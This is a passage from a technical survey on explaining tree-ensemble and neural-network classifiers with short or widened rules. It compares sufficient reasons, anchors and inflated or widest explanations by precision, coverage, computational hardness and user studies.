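In other recent work, Hu and colleagues make exact explanations faster by replacing the boosted trees with rule ensembles, which are easier to check. Each rule adds a weight to a class's score only when its conditions hold. On 21 tabular datasets, the rule ensembles had 130 rules on average, compared with 401 distinct paths in the boosted trees. Test accuracy was nearly the same (0.931 for the rule ensembles and 0.933 for the boosted trees), and the average time to find a sufficient reason fell from 0.72 seconds to 0.09.

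Rounding the weights to one decimal place made the search faster still. Combined with a new logical encoding, it reduced the average time for rule ensembles to 0.01 seconds, while test accuracy fell to 0.923. On images of handwritten digits, explanations using MaxSAT took an average of 3,773 seconds for boosted trees and 3,286 seconds for rule ensembles. With rounding and the new encoding, the averages were 144 and 24 seconds. Most of the improvement on images therefore came from the rounding and the encoding rather than the switch to rules. Rounding lowered the accuracy of the rule ensembles by two to five percentage points but barely affected that of the boosted trees.

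These experiments measured speed, not rule length. The guarantee applies only to the rounded model, so a rule might have exceptions in the original model wherever the two models disagree.

The same issue arises when a single decision tree replaces the boosted model. Audemard, Coste-Marquis and colleagues (2026), in *A Rectification-Based Approach for Distilling Boosted Trees into Decision Trees*, start with an ordinary tree and correct it whenever it disagrees with the boosted model on a new input. For each correction, they find a rule with no exceptions for the boosted model's prediction and change the tree to match that rule.

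In the paper's example, a boosted model grants a loan only to customers with a salary above 30,000 and a permanent job. The initial tree also grants loans to some customers who earn between 20,000 and 30,000. When one of them applies, the method finds the rule "salary not above 30,000, so decline" and applies it throughout the tree. This also corrects the decision for other customers in that salary range.

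After enough corrections, a program can find sufficient reasons quickly from the tree alone. Audemard and colleagues found that this saved time on average, even though the tree grew considerably. In the worst case, a tree that matches the boosted model exactly must be exponentially larger than the model.

Until the tree matches the boosted model, the tree's rules may not hold for the boosted model. After the correction in the example, the tree still approves everyone who earns more than 30,000 and has repaid an earlier loan. This rule has no exceptions in the tree, but the boosted model declines those without a permanent job. If half of these customers have no permanent job, the rule's precision for the boosted model is 0.5.

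## Shorter rules that allow some exceptions

A sufficient reason has no exceptions at all, and the conditions that exclude the last few can halve a rule's coverage or worse. If a few exceptions are tolerable, a shorter rule may do. A probabilistic sufficient reason is a set S of features for which

P( f(z) = f(x) | z agrees with x on S ) ≥ τ

while no smaller part of S reaches the same threshold. The left-hand side is the precision of the rule that fixes those features at their values in x. Anchors applies a similar threshold, but it estimates precision from samples and does not check whether a smaller part of the rule would be enough.

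Researchers either fix the precision and look for the shortest rule that reaches it, or fix the length and look for the most precise rule. For the lender's applicant with all four features, lowering τ from 0.95 to 0.75 replaces {a, b} with {a}. This raises coverage from 0.25 to 0.5, but one in four of the applicants covered is then an exception. If the length is fixed instead, the most precise rule with one condition is also {a}, and the most precise with two is {a, b}. Allowing a third condition does not increase precision.

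Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) imagine a loan applicant whose approval takes six conditions to guarantee, including citizenship and the age of the account. With a size budget of two conditions, the rule might require only an income of at least 65,000 and a debt-to-income ratio of at most 30%. The model might still decline 2% of applicants who meet both. Since a size budget doesn't ensure that the rule is reliable, the reader also needs to see its precision.

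### Counting exceptions in a decision tree

Izza and colleagues (2022) calculate precision exactly for decision trees. For each path in the tree, they count the inputs that follow the path and satisfy the rule by multiplying together the number of values that both allow for each feature. Precision is the total count for paths with the original prediction divided by the total count for all paths.

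In one example, three features have four, four and two possible values, which gives 32 combinations. A rule that fixes the first and third features covers 4 combinations and has no exceptions. A rule that fixes only the third covers 16, and 15 of them keep the prediction, a precision of 0.9375. A threshold of 0.93 therefore allows the rule to drop its condition on the first feature and cover four times as many combinations.

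Izza and colleagues tested two algorithms on the seven datasets they had used to check anchors, with trees at most 16 levels deep. One uses a solver to find the smallest acceptable set of features. The other takes the features on the input's path and removes them one at a time, starting with those whose removal lowers precision the least. The table gives average results for the solver.

| Dataset | Length (no exceptions) | Length (τ = 0.95) | Length (τ = 0.90) | Precision (τ = 0.90) |
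|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 6.8 | 6.2 | 5.6 | 94.6% |
| Dermatology | 4.4 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 98.8% |
| Chess endgames | 4.8 | 3.9 | 3.2 | 95.4% |
| Letter | 8.2 | 8.0 | 7.7 | 97.7% |
| Soybean | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.1 | 98.1% |
| Spambase | 7.4 | 3.7 | 2.4 | 92.4% |
| Texture | 6.2 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 98.5% |

The largest reduction was on Spambase, a dataset for detecting unwanted email. Among the 254 Spambase inputs whose exception-free rule had more than seven features, the average rule length fell from 10.0 features to 5.1 at a threshold of 0.95, with a precision of 95.9%. At a threshold of 0.90, the average length fell to 3.1. Long rules on other datasets shrank much less at 0.95, from 8.2 features to 7.3 on Adult and from 8.9 to 8.7 on Letter.

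On four datasets, average precision stayed above 97% even at a threshold of 0.90, presumably because removing one more feature would usually have taken precision below the threshold. Adult, chess endgames and Spambase, the only datasets with just two classes, had the largest proportional reductions in rule length. This may be because an input that breaks a condition can more easily end up in a different class when there are many classes.

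Removing features one at a time took no more than about 0.01 seconds on average and gave rules at most 0.2 features longer than the solver's. Between 96.4% and 100% of these rules contained no removable group of features.

Izza and colleagues did not report coverage. If all combinations of values are equally likely, as they assume, removing five features multiplies coverage by at least 32, because each feature has at least two values. Real emails are far from uniformly distributed, since most of the words that Spambase counts are absent from most messages, so both the precision and the gain in coverage could be quite different for them.

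Forests and boosted trees are harder to handle. The solvers for exception-free rules that the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes only need to detect whether an exception exists, but a threshold below 1 requires an estimate of how many there are. In 2023, Izza and colleagues developed two ways to estimate this for random forests with majority voting, one using approximate counting and the other sampling. They also applied them to binarised neural networks, whose weights and internal signals are all +1 or −1, and found rules one-third to two-thirds shorter than exception-free ones. Their logical encodings do not cover boosted trees, which add up numerical outputs.

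### Searches that miss a short rule

A program that removes conditions one at a time can stop too early when the threshold is below 1, as the three-feature tree from Arenas and colleagues showed, and the loss of coverage can be large. For example, a model might have two features, each with ten equally likely values, and change its answer only when exactly one feature matches the explained input. Fixing both features gives a precision of 1. Fixing only one gives 0.1, because the other matches only one time in ten. Fixing neither gives 0.82, since the probability of exactly one match is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18.

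At a threshold of 0.8, the empty rule is therefore acceptable. A program that starts with both features fixed never reaches the empty rule, because removing either feature lowers precision to 0.1. It instead returns the rule that fixes both features, which covers only 1% of inputs.

Adding conditions one at a time can also go wrong. Blanc, Lange and Tan (2021), in *Provably efficient, succinct, and precise explanations*, describe a model that outputs yes when exactly one of two particular yes/no features is yes, regardless of the others. Fixing both relevant features gives a precision of 1, but fixing either one alone leaves it at 0.5, the same as fixing an irrelevant feature. A search like Anchors, which picks conditions by their gain in precision, therefore has no basis for choosing its first condition and may add every irrelevant feature before it finds the relevant ones.

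With 100 features, a beam width of 1 and random choices between ties, the search would add about 33 irrelevant features on average before finding a relevant one. It would add the other relevant feature next, because that raises precision to 1. A wider beam would help here, but Blanc and colleagues note that beam search also fails on similar examples.

### How hard it is to find the shortest rule

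To find the shortest rule, a program has to search through sets of features and count the exceptions to each. For models described as general logical circuits, deciding whether an acceptable rule with at most k features exists is complete for NP^PP, a complexity class that combines these two difficulties. Returning all d features gives a rule within a factor of d of the shortest, but Blanc and colleagues also cite a proof that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a factor of d^(1−α) for any α > 0.

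Koriche and colleagues report that the same limit on approximation holds for single decision trees. They also report that a small k does not remove the difficulty, because the exponent in the running time probably has to grow with k, even when the rules allow no exceptions and the model is a neural network in which raising a feature never lowers the output. These are worst-case results, and the solver of Izza and colleagues averaged under 20 seconds on every dataset in the table above.

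Blanc and colleagues found an efficient algorithm for a less demanding task. Their theorem assumes that all features are yes/no and all inputs are equally likely. For at least a fraction 1 − δ of inputs, the algorithm finds a rule with precision of at least 1 − ε. The rule's length is at most a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the model's average certificate complexity, which is the length of the shortest exception-free rule averaged over all inputs. For the lender's model, this average is just over 2.

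The algorithm follows the input through a decision tree that approximates the model, computing only the nodes it visits. At each node, it picks the feature that does most to make the prediction stable under random changes. In the example with two relevant features, if each feature has a 10% chance of being redrawn at random, the model's answer changes 9.5% of the time. Fixing either relevant feature lowers this to 5%, while fixing an irrelevant one leaves it at 9.5%, so the algorithm picks the relevant features first. It tests the resulting rule on samples before returning it.

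This is consistent with the hardness results. The algorithm may fail on some inputs, and the theorem compares a rule's length with the model's average, which may be much greater than the length of the shortest rule for the input being explained.

The theorem establishes that rule length need not grow with the number of features, but its practical value is limited because the bound in its proof grows with the 27th power of 1/(εδ). With ε and δ both at 0.05, that factor alone is about 10⁷⁰, far more than the number of features in any dataset. For models in which changing a feature from no to yes never lowers the output, *A Query-Optimal Algorithm for Finding Counterfactuals* (2022) uses a procedure that needs few calls to the model to find exception-free rules that are small but not necessarily the shortest.

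### Weighted explanations with a size budget

Koriche and colleagues replace the conjunction with a short weighted sum. They code a yes as +1 and a no as −1, and code the model's two classes the same way. A sparse linear explanation has at most k non-zero weights, and its weighted sum for the explained input must equal the model's output. It covers every input with that same sum, including inputs whose differences from the explained one cancel out when weighted and added.

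Suppose the lender's applicant has a and b but not c. Weights of 1 for a and 0.5 each for b and c give 1 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, which stands for approval. The sum is 1 only for applicants who have a and exactly one of b and c. They all have at least 5 points, so there are no exceptions. The explanation covers a quarter of applicants, twice as many as a rule that fixes all three features. The ordinary rule {a, b} covers just as many here, and a reader can check it without arithmetic.

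Weights are more useful when the model outputs a number. In one of Koriche and colleagues' examples, a customer's 8% interest rate is the sum of −3 points for a low debt ratio and +11 for a short credit history. A list of the two features would not show that one lowers the rate and the other raises it.

Finding the most precise set of weights is NP^PP-hard for neural networks, so Koriche and colleagues minimise a different error. For a classifier, what they call the relevance error is 1 minus precision. The fidelity error is the average, over altered inputs, of one quarter of the squared difference between the weighted sum and the model's output. Each altered input keeps each original feature value with probability 1/(1 + e^(−σ)), so a larger σ keeps the altered inputs closer to the original. They prove that

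relevance error ≤ (1 + e^(−σ))^k × fidelity error

The proof first considers the inputs that the explanation covers. On these inputs, the explanation's weighted sum equals the original prediction, so its average error equals the relevance error. The fidelity error averages over all altered inputs, including these, so it is at least the relevance error times the coverage. Coverage is at least the probability that an altered input keeps the original values of all k weighted features, which is (1 + e^(−σ))^(−k).

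With five weights, the factor is 32 at σ = 0, about 4.8 at σ = 1 and 1.9 at σ = 2. At σ = 1, a fidelity error of 0.1 guarantees precision of only about 0.52. High precision does not guarantee a low fidelity error, because an explanation can be precise where it applies and still fit the model badly elsewhere.

Koriche and colleagues tested their approach on neural networks trained on 16 datasets, half for classification and half for predicting numbers. They explained ten inputs from each dataset, with a budget of five weights and σ = 1. On the classification datasets, their exact solver's explanations had an average precision between 0.775 (Nomao) and 0.993 (Credit Approval), with 0.906 on Adult. Only Credit Approval exceeded 0.95, the precision that Anchors normally requires, so five weights were often too few to reach that level.

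LIME was less precise on all eight classification datasets, with a precision of 0.595 on Nomao and 0.957 on Credit Approval, even though it usually had a lower fidelity error. Its weighted sum never equalled the model's output for the explained input, so the bound did not apply to it. A faster algorithm from Koriche and colleagues gave nearly the same precision as their solver in about a tenth of a second, while the solver often reached its 120-second limit on the larger datasets.

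These experiments compared only linear explanations, so they do not show whether five weights are more precise than an ordinary rule with five conditions. The budget also counts yes/no columns such as "age in the second range", not original features. The experiments altered each column independently, so an altered input could place a person in two age ranges at once.

On Adult, raising σ from 0 to 1.75 cut the relevance error to about a third of its original value with the same budget. The explanations became more precise partly because the test used inputs closer to the original.

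### Leaving out inputs that cannot occur

A rule can also become shorter without allowing any real exceptions. The only exceptions to the lender's rule {a} are applicants with a but neither b nor c. Suppose every applicant with a also has b or c. Then no such applicants exist, and {a} has no exceptions. If the 14 remaining combinations are equally likely, replacing {a, b} with {a} raises coverage from 0.29 to 0.43.

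Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, prove that every sufficient reason over all inputs contains one that is sufficient over the allowed inputs. The shortest rule for the allowed inputs is therefore never longer than the shortest rule for all inputs.

A shorter rule may not cover more people, however. One of their examples is a classifier that answers yes for anyone who is female or pregnant. When it answers no for a man, an ordinary sufficient reason must include both "male" and "not pregnant". If only women can be pregnant, "male" is enough, but this shorter rule covers exactly the same people.

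Constraints can also produce redundant rules. For a pregnant woman, "female" and "pregnant" are both sufficient reasons with one condition, but "female" covers everyone that "pregnant" covers and more. Cooper and Amgoud therefore keep an exception-free rule only if no other such rule covers all the same cases and more.

The number of redundant rules can be very large. Suppose a model depends on one yes/no feature, which is yes exactly when at least 10 of 20 other features are yes. For an input with a yes on all 21 features, any 10 of the 20 form a sufficient reason. This gives 184,756 rules with ten conditions each, none of which includes the feature the model uses. A single condition on that feature covers every input that those rules cover. Removing conditions one at a time could return any of the ten-condition rules, depending on the order.

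Checking constraints makes the search much harder, so Cooper and Amgoud also consider rules that need to hold only on a sample, such as a dataset. These are easier to find and can be shorter, because rare exceptions may be missing from the sample. The guarantee is weaker, especially if a program chose the rule because it had no exceptions in that same sample. Two of these rules with opposite predictions can also apply to the same input if it is outside the sample. Cooper and Amgoud found that sample-based rules lose a property that keeps a set of explanations coherent.

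### Whether a precision below 1 is informative

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* raises a more basic objection to such rules by proving that anchors with exceptions can be "fully uninformative". The objection concerns what a reader learns from an explanation beyond the prediction itself.

Let F be the set of models that the reader considers possible. Learning the prediction for x rules out the models that give a different output for x, which leaves the set F_predict. If the reader also learns an anchor and its precision p, this leaves a smaller set, F_explain, of the models in F_predict for which the anchor has precision p.

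The explanation is informative for a given n if, with positive probability over n randomly drawn inputs, some model in F_predict gives those inputs a pattern of outputs that no model in F_explain can give. Anchors with a given precision are "fully uninformative" for F if, for every model in F and almost every explained input, no such anchor is informative for any n.

The theorem assumes numerical features whose distribution has a positive density everywhere. If F contains decision trees of any depth, anchors with a precision strictly between 0 and 1 are fully uninformative in this sense. They become informative if the precision is 1 or the depth of the trees has a fixed limit.

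If 20 applicants satisfy an anchor with a precision of 0.95, a deep enough tree can put each of them in a tiny leaf, give all 20 the opposite prediction, and adjust its predictions elsewhere so that the anchor's precision is still exactly 0.95. The anchor therefore rules out no pattern of predictions for those 20 people. With a precision of 1, which allows no exceptions, the tree could not give any of them the opposite prediction. A tree of limited depth can run out of leaves while fitting the sample, and then it cannot adjust the precision separately.

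This argument constructs the tree after choosing the 20 applicants, but in practice the model usually comes first. If 20 covered applicants are then drawn at random from the distribution used to measure precision, on average one will be an exception. The probability that all 20 are exceptions is about 10⁻²⁶. An anchor can therefore support a strong statistical conclusion even when it cannot support a certain one. The paper leaves conclusions that hold only with high probability to future work.

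The lender's rule {a} has a precision of 0.75, but the model declines every applicant who has a and neither b nor c. The average of 0.75 is useful to someone monitoring many randomly drawn applications, but not to an applicant in that position.

The theorem also does not cover data with a finite number of possible inputs, like the lender's. If {a} has a precision of 0.75, the model approves exactly six of the eight combinations with a, so a reader who knows the precision can rule out any model that declines more than two of them.

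Limiting the depth of the trees may add little for large ensembles. A boosted model of 100 trees, each six levels deep, is equivalent to one tree of at most 600 levels. If that limit is all the reader knows, the proof guarantees an informative anchor only for samples of about 2⁶⁰⁰ inputs. Collecting more anchors doesn't solve the problem either, because the negative result also holds for any finite number of non-overlapping anchors.

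A rule with a precision of 1 has no exceptions and counts as informative if its coverage is above zero, but it may cover too few inputs to be useful. The paper presents informativeness as a minimum requirement and notes that uninformative explanations can still help with debugging or exploring data. It focuses on legal and safety-critical uses, where people may rely on an explanation to be certain about other cases.

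## Widening the conditions instead of removing them

A rule's coverage depends on both the number of conditions and the range of values each one allows. Many methods for finding sufficient reasons fix each feature they keep at its exact value in the explained input. With numerical features, a rule built this way covers almost nothing, even if it is short.

*Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles (Extended Version)* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts disease risk from a patient's blood type, age (20 to 80) and weight (50 to 150 kilograms). It predicts high risk when age is at least 60 and weight is at least 80. For a patient aged 65 who weighs 85 kilograms, the sufficient reason is "age = 65 and weight = 85", which doesn't apply to anyone aged 66. The widest rule with no exceptions is "age 60 to 80 and weight 80 to 150".

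Both rules have two conditions and a precision of 1. The widest rule covers a third of the ages and 70% of the weights, or about 23% of inputs if all ages and weights are equally likely. The exact rule covers a single age and weight, which is one combination in 6,161 if both are whole numbers.

Widening can't help with yes/no features. The lender's rule {a, b} requires a yes on each feature, so the only way to relax either condition is to remove it.

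### Inflated explanations

*Delivering Inflated Explanations* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2023) defines an inflated explanation as a sufficient reason that replaces each exact value with a set of values containing the explained input's own. Every input whose values for those features all lie in these sets must get the same prediction, and no set can grow without including an input that gets a different prediction.

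The algorithm widens one feature at a time:

1. It picks an order for the features in the sufficient reason.
2. For a categorical feature, it tries each other value in turn, and keeps the value if a solver finds no exception.
3. For a numerical feature, it checks whether the upper limit can rise to the feature's maximum. If not, it raises the limit in small steps until an exception appears, then goes back one step. It lowers the lower limit in the same way.
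4. It keeps the widened set while it works on the next feature.

In one example, a model predicts accident risk from three age groups and six car colours. For a young adult with a red car, the exact rule covers one of the 18 combinations. The algorithm adds seniors to the age condition, then blue, green and black to the colour condition. The rule now covers all eight combinations that the model classifies as risky.

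For numerical features, the size of the steps matters. In another example, a student's final score is either a research project mark or a weighted average of quiz (30%), exam (60%) and homework (10%) marks, whichever is higher. A score of at least 7 but below 9 earns a B. If a student has a quiz mark of 5 and a project mark of 8, those two values form a sufficient reason for the B, because the student gets it whatever the exam and homework marks are.

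Full marks on the exam and homework contribute 7 points, so the quiz must contribute less than 2, which requires a mark below about 6.67. The algorithm widens the range in steps of 0.2, so it stops at 6.6. The final rule allows quiz marks from 0 to 6.6 and project marks from 7 to 8.8, which covers about 12% of inputs if all marks are equally likely. With steps of 1, the algorithm would stop at 6 for the quiz and 8 for the project, and the rule would cover only 6%.

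Rocha Filho, da Rocha Neto and Rocha (2026), in *Generalizing Logic-based Explanations for Machine Learning Classifiers via Optimization*, avoid steps by having a solver find the nearest value at which the prediction changes. Tree models don't need steps either, because they compare each feature with a finite number of thresholds. The algorithm can move a limit from one threshold to the next.

In 2023, Izza and colleagues tested their algorithm on random forests of 100 trees across 38 datasets. The algorithm widened conditions on all but three datasets, which have only yes/no features. Computing an inflated explanation took about 7 seconds on average, and 144 seconds on the slowest dataset. They reported how many values or intervals the algorithm added, but not how much coverage increased. Hundreds of extra intervals may still add little coverage if the thresholds are close together.

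### Why the order of widening matters

In the disease example, the order makes no difference because the high-risk region is a rectangle. Most models don't have rectangular regions. Suppose a lender gives each applicant two scores, x and y, each from 0 to 10, and approves the applicant if x + y is at least 10. One applicant has x = 9 and y = 6. Neither score guarantees approval by itself, so the sufficient reason contains both.

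| Widened first | Resulting rule | Coverage if scores are uniform |
|---|---|---|
| x | x ≥ 4 and y ≥ 6 | 0.24 |
| y | x ≥ 9 and y ≥ 1 | 0.09 |
| Widest possible rule | x ≥ 5 and y ≥ 5 | 0.25 |

Widening the limit on either score first leaves the algorithm no room to widen the other. None of the three rules has exceptions, and the first two can't be widened any further. Yet one of those two covers almost three times as many applicants as the other, and neither order of widening gives the widest rule.

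A reader can't work out the ranges separately and then combine them, because they depend on one another. *Interpretable Regional Descriptors* (Dandl, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2023) describes a 22-year-old customer who asks to borrow 4,000 euros, and whom a model rates as a moderate risk. If only one feature changes, the rating stays the same for any amount from 2,127 to 8,424 euros, or for any age from 19 to 75. When all the features can vary together, the rule covers only amounts from 4,000 to 5,389 euros and ages from 19 to 22.

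Rocha Filho and colleagues reduce the effect of the order by widening in two rounds. The first round moves each limit part of the way, such as half, and the second moves each as far as it can still go. For the applicant above, starting with x and going halfway in the first round gives a coverage of 0.249 instead of 0.24. Starting with y gives 0.174 instead of 0.09, so the order still affects coverage.

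They compared one round with two on linear support vector machines and small neural networks, using 12 datasets. For one iris flower, using two rounds instead of one narrowed the range for sepal width but widened those for petal length and petal width, and the rule covered 13 flowers in the dataset instead of eight. For one wine, a single round left the range for flavanoids at 0.34 to 0.34, effectively an exact value. Two rounds widened it to 0.34 to 0.48.

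The average gain was proportionally largest for neural networks on a glass dataset, where coverage rose from 1.46 records to 2.52. On a banknote dataset of 1,372 records, coverage for the linear model's rules rose from 36 records to 51. Some rules became narrower, though, and on one dataset the linear model's average coverage fell by about 1%.

### Searching for the widest rule

Instead of widening a rule and accepting where it stops, the 2025 method from Izza and colleagues searches for the exception-free rule with the greatest coverage, which they call the most general explanation. They measure coverage by volume. If the rule allows the range Eᵢ for feature i, and the feature's full range is Dᵢ, then

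volume(R) = product over all features of ( length of Eᵢ / length of Dᵢ )

A feature not in the rule contributes a factor of 1. The solver maximises the logarithm of the volume, which turns the product into a sum.

The thresholds in the trees limit the number of ranges to consider. For example, a forest of three trees that classifies irises compares petal width with 0.75, 1.55 and 1.65. If petal width can be anything from 0 to 3, these thresholds divide it into four intervals, and the forest treats all values within an interval alike. For a flower with a petal width of 0.2, the range must start at 0 and can end only at 0.75, 1.55, 1.65 or 3.

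The search then alternates between two solvers:

1. The first solver proposes the rule with the greatest volume among those not yet excluded.
2. The second solver looks for a covered input with a different prediction.
3. If it finds one, the program excludes every rule that covers this counterexample and returns to the first step.
4. If there is none, the search ends.

Since the candidates come in order of decreasing volume, the first one without exceptions is the widest such rule. For the flower above, which the forest classifies as setosa, the first candidate is the empty rule. A counterexample is the same flower with a petal width of 0.8, which the forest classifies as versicolor. Any remaining rule must require a petal width below 0.75, so the next candidate has that as its only condition. Two of the three trees vote for setosa whenever this condition holds, so the search ends with a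 rule that covers a quarter of the volume.

A counterexample often differs from the explained input in several features. The next rule must exclude the counterexample's value for at least one of these features, and the solver picks the choice that keeps the most volume. In the worst case, the number of rounds grows exponentially with both the number of features and the number of intervals.

### How much coverage the search gained

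Izza and colleagues compared the search with ordinary inflation on 12 numerical datasets with 3 to 21 features. They explained majority-vote forests, using 25 inputs per dataset, and boosted trees built with the XGBoost library. The table gives the average percentage of the volume that the rules covered on eight of the datasets.

| Dataset | Forest, ordinary | Forest, widest | Boosted trees, ordinary | Boosted trees, widest |
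|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid (21 features) | 2.59 | 8.94 | 1.34 | 17.77 |
| Appendicitis | 5.30 | 18.44 | 6.59 | 24.26 |
| Banknotes | 11.84 | 24.11 | 18.21 | 21.33 |
| Breast cancer | 15.39 | 23.27 | 0.38 | 2.21 |
| Liver disorders | 0.39 | 4.20 | 0.49 | 2.78 |
| Cars | 52.42 | 53.61 | 26.54 | 26.91 |
| Iris | 9.65 | 9.85 | 20.63 | 22.29 |
| Wine | 1.51 | 3.49 | 6.18 | 14.02 |

Average coverage at least doubled on six of the 12 datasets for forests and on five for boosted trees. On cars and iris, ordinary inflation was already close to the best possible. The widest rules for boosted trees covered less than those for forests on eight datasets and more on four. This is only weak evidence that boosting makes rules narrower, because the two kinds of model may have differed in size and accuracy.

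The gain required more computing time than ordinary inflation, which took less than a second on average for every forest. With an integer-programming solver, the search took between 0.14 seconds (cars) and 196 seconds (wine) and finished every forest input within the 15-minute limit. With a MaxSAT solver, it ran out of time on 34 of the 300 forest inputs, or on 68 with a simpler encoding of the ranges. For boosted trees, only the integer-programming solver was tried, and the average time ranged from 0.18 to 84 seconds.

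The widest rules were about as short as the ordinary ones. For forests, their average number of features was lower on five datasets, the same on three and slightly higher on four. The largest reduction was on wine, from 11.2 features to 4.3. These lengths count a range as one condition even if it has both an upper and a lower limit. Izza and colleagues give no lengths for boosted trees.

The widest rule can also be longer than the shortest one. Suppose the lender with two scores explains its approval of an applicant with x = 10 and y = 6. The condition x = 10 is sufficient by itself, but it cannot be widened, since an applicant with x = 9.9 and y = 0 is declined. The rule "x ≥ 5 and y ≥ 5" has one more condition and covers a quarter of applicants. Ordinary inflation would not find this rule if it started from a sufficient reason without y.

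### When the model's internals are unavailable

The search above relies on a solver that can analyze every tree. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2024), in *Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations*, instead look for the largest box by sampling a model's outputs. Their box marks where a simple local model agrees with the complex one, and a rule is the special case in which the simple model always predicts the same class. They proved that the number of model evaluations needed to get within even a fixed factor of the largest volume can grow exponentially with the number of features. Their bound is on the order of 252 evaluations for ten features and 155 million for 30.

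Their practical method finds a range for each feature separately, then merges the features into larger and larger groups, searching only within the ranges already found. It guarantees with 99% confidence that the two models agree on at least 99% of the box. On artificial data with ten features and a linear local model, its boxes captured 53% of the cluster of points around the explained input. A method that widened the sides step by step captured 14% because it got stuck.

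### Volume and real cases

A rule's volume doesn't determine how many people it applies to. Hatwell and colleagues' two-condition rule for the Adult data covered more than half of the training records, even though it limited capital gain to about 5,800 dollars. Capital gain in this dataset goes up to 99,999 dollars, so the condition spans only about 6% of the range in dollars, but about 75% on the logarithmic scale. Changing the scale affects neither the people covered nor the model's predictions, but it could change which rule a search by volume selects.

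Izza and colleagues also define a measure that replaces each range's length with the share of training records that fall in it. This solves the problem of scale, but the measure still multiplies the shares as if the features were independent. If half of all patients are at least 60 years old and half weigh at least 80 kilograms, the product is 25%, but the true share who meet both conditions could be anywhere from 0% to 50%.

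Volume also exaggerates differences when there are many features. On a diabetes dataset with ten features, the boxes that Havasi and colleagues found with a linear local model typically had about 20,000 times the volume of the step-by-step boxes. Making each of the ten ranges 2.7 times as long would produce that difference. Similarly, Izza and colleagues report that for one boosted-tree prediction on the liver data, the widest rule had 98,379 times the volume of the ordinary one.

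Widening a rule's conditions can increase its coverage of real records much less than its coverage of artificial inputs. Rocha Filho and colleagues compared their two-round method with the one-round method for neural networks on a breast cancer dataset with 30 features, using artificial inputs that differed from the explained one by at most 0.1% of each feature's range. The two-round method covered more artificial inputs for 136 of the explained inputs, but it covered more real records in only two cases. On all five datasets with 13 or more features, widening did little to help rules apply to other real cases, as the average rule covered between one and about two records, including the explained one.

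### How preset bins limit widening

The ranges in an anchor come from preset bins. Dandl and colleagues explain that Anchors can't adjust these ranges during its search. Without bins, the method could only fix a numerical feature at its exact value or leave it out.

Suppose the bins for the disease model have edges at ages 35, 50 and 65, and at weights of 75, 100 and 125 kilograms. For the patient aged 65 who weighs 85 kilograms, the highest lower limit a rule can set on weight is 75, but the model's cut-off is 80. The most precise rule is "age at least 65 and weight at least 75", with a precision of 0.933 if inputs are uniform, so no rule reaches 0.95. If the edge were at 82 instead of 75, the rule would have no exceptions, but it would cover 17% of inputs instead of the possible 23%. Using a tree model's own thresholds as bin edges avoids this loss, because its predictions can change only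 at those thresholds.

Dandl and colleagues compared Anchors with three methods that adjust the limits as they search, using six datasets and four kinds of model, none of them boosted trees. They gave Anchors a precision threshold of 1 and 20 bins for each numerical feature. Overall, the other three methods had better coverage and precision. Some of this difference may come from the search methods rather than the bins.

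A further experiment repaired the finished rules by cutting away parts with exceptions and then adding neighbouring strips where new samples showed no exceptions. This improved the average coverage and precision of all four methods and made their results more alike. For Anchors, the share of rules that could not be widened further, judging by uniform samples, rose from 16% to 40%. The average number of calls to the model rose from about 26,000 to 94,000.

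*QCBA* (2017) describes a similar repair for classifiers made of many rules, in which the preset intervals are replaced after the rules have been learned. It also defines a rule's density, which relates the number of records the rule classifies correctly to the rule's volume. A rule that is wide only because it spans empty space has a low density.

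## What people gain from shorter or wider rules

Whether a shorter or wider rule helps depends on the reader's goal. Coverage matters most to someone who wants to predict the model's answers for other people. For an applicant checking one decision, the rule only has to cover that applicant, so length matters more. Someone deciding whether to trust the model wants to know what it relies on, and neither length nor coverage shows that directly.

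### Predicting a model from its anchors

In 2018, Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors on 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. Each student saw ten of a model's predictions and then predicted its output for ten new people, for ten more after seeing one explanation, and for another ten after seeing a second. They were to answer only when very confident and otherwise to choose "I don't know". Each student saw anchors for one dataset and LIME explanations, which list up to five features with weights, for the other.

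| Dataset | Explanations seen | Answers that were right | Cases answered | Seconds per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | none | 54.8% | 79.6% | 29.8 |
| Adult | one LIME | 68.3% | 89.2% | 28.5 |
| Adult | one anchor | 100.0% | 43.1% | 13.0 |
| Adult | two LIME | 89.9% | 78.5% | 37.8 |
| Adult | two anchors | 87.4% | 62.3% | 10.5 |
| Recidivism | none | 83.1% | 63.5% | 35.7 |
| Recidivism | one LIME | 98.1% | 55.4% | 24.6 |
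| Recidivism | one anchor | 97.8% | 24.6% | 14.4 |
| Recidivism | two LIME | 72.9% | 63.1% | 24.4 |
| Recidivism | two anchors | 95.8% | 45.4% | 19.2 |

After seeing one explanation on the Adult data, students with an anchor made no mistakes but answered fewer than half the cases. Multiplying average precision by the average share of cases answered gives a rough comparison over all cases. Students with LIME were right in about 61% of cases and wrong in 28%, while those with an anchor were right in 43% and never wrong. The anchor was more useful if a wrong answer did at least 0.63 times as much harm as a right answer did good. On the recidivism data, one LIME explanation was more useful than one anchor, because students answered more than twice as many cases with nearly the same precision.

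A second anchor on Adult raised the share of cases students answered to 62.3%, but the share of those answers that were right fell from 100% to 87.4%. Ribeiro and colleagues don't explain the fall. Students may have applied the anchors to people they did not cover, or mixed conditions from the two rules. Chance could also have played a part, because the perfect score after one anchor comes from only about 56 answers if half the students saw anchors for Adult.

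The anchor's guarantee alone also can't explain that score, because the average anchor on Adult covered about a tenth of people or fewer. Students who answered 43.1% of cases must have seen unusually wide anchors or also used the predictions they had browsed.

The anchors in this study had one to five conditions, and the study compared them with weighted lists, not with longer rules. Its results therefore can't show whether cutting a rule from 20 conditions to five would help anyone predict a model's output.

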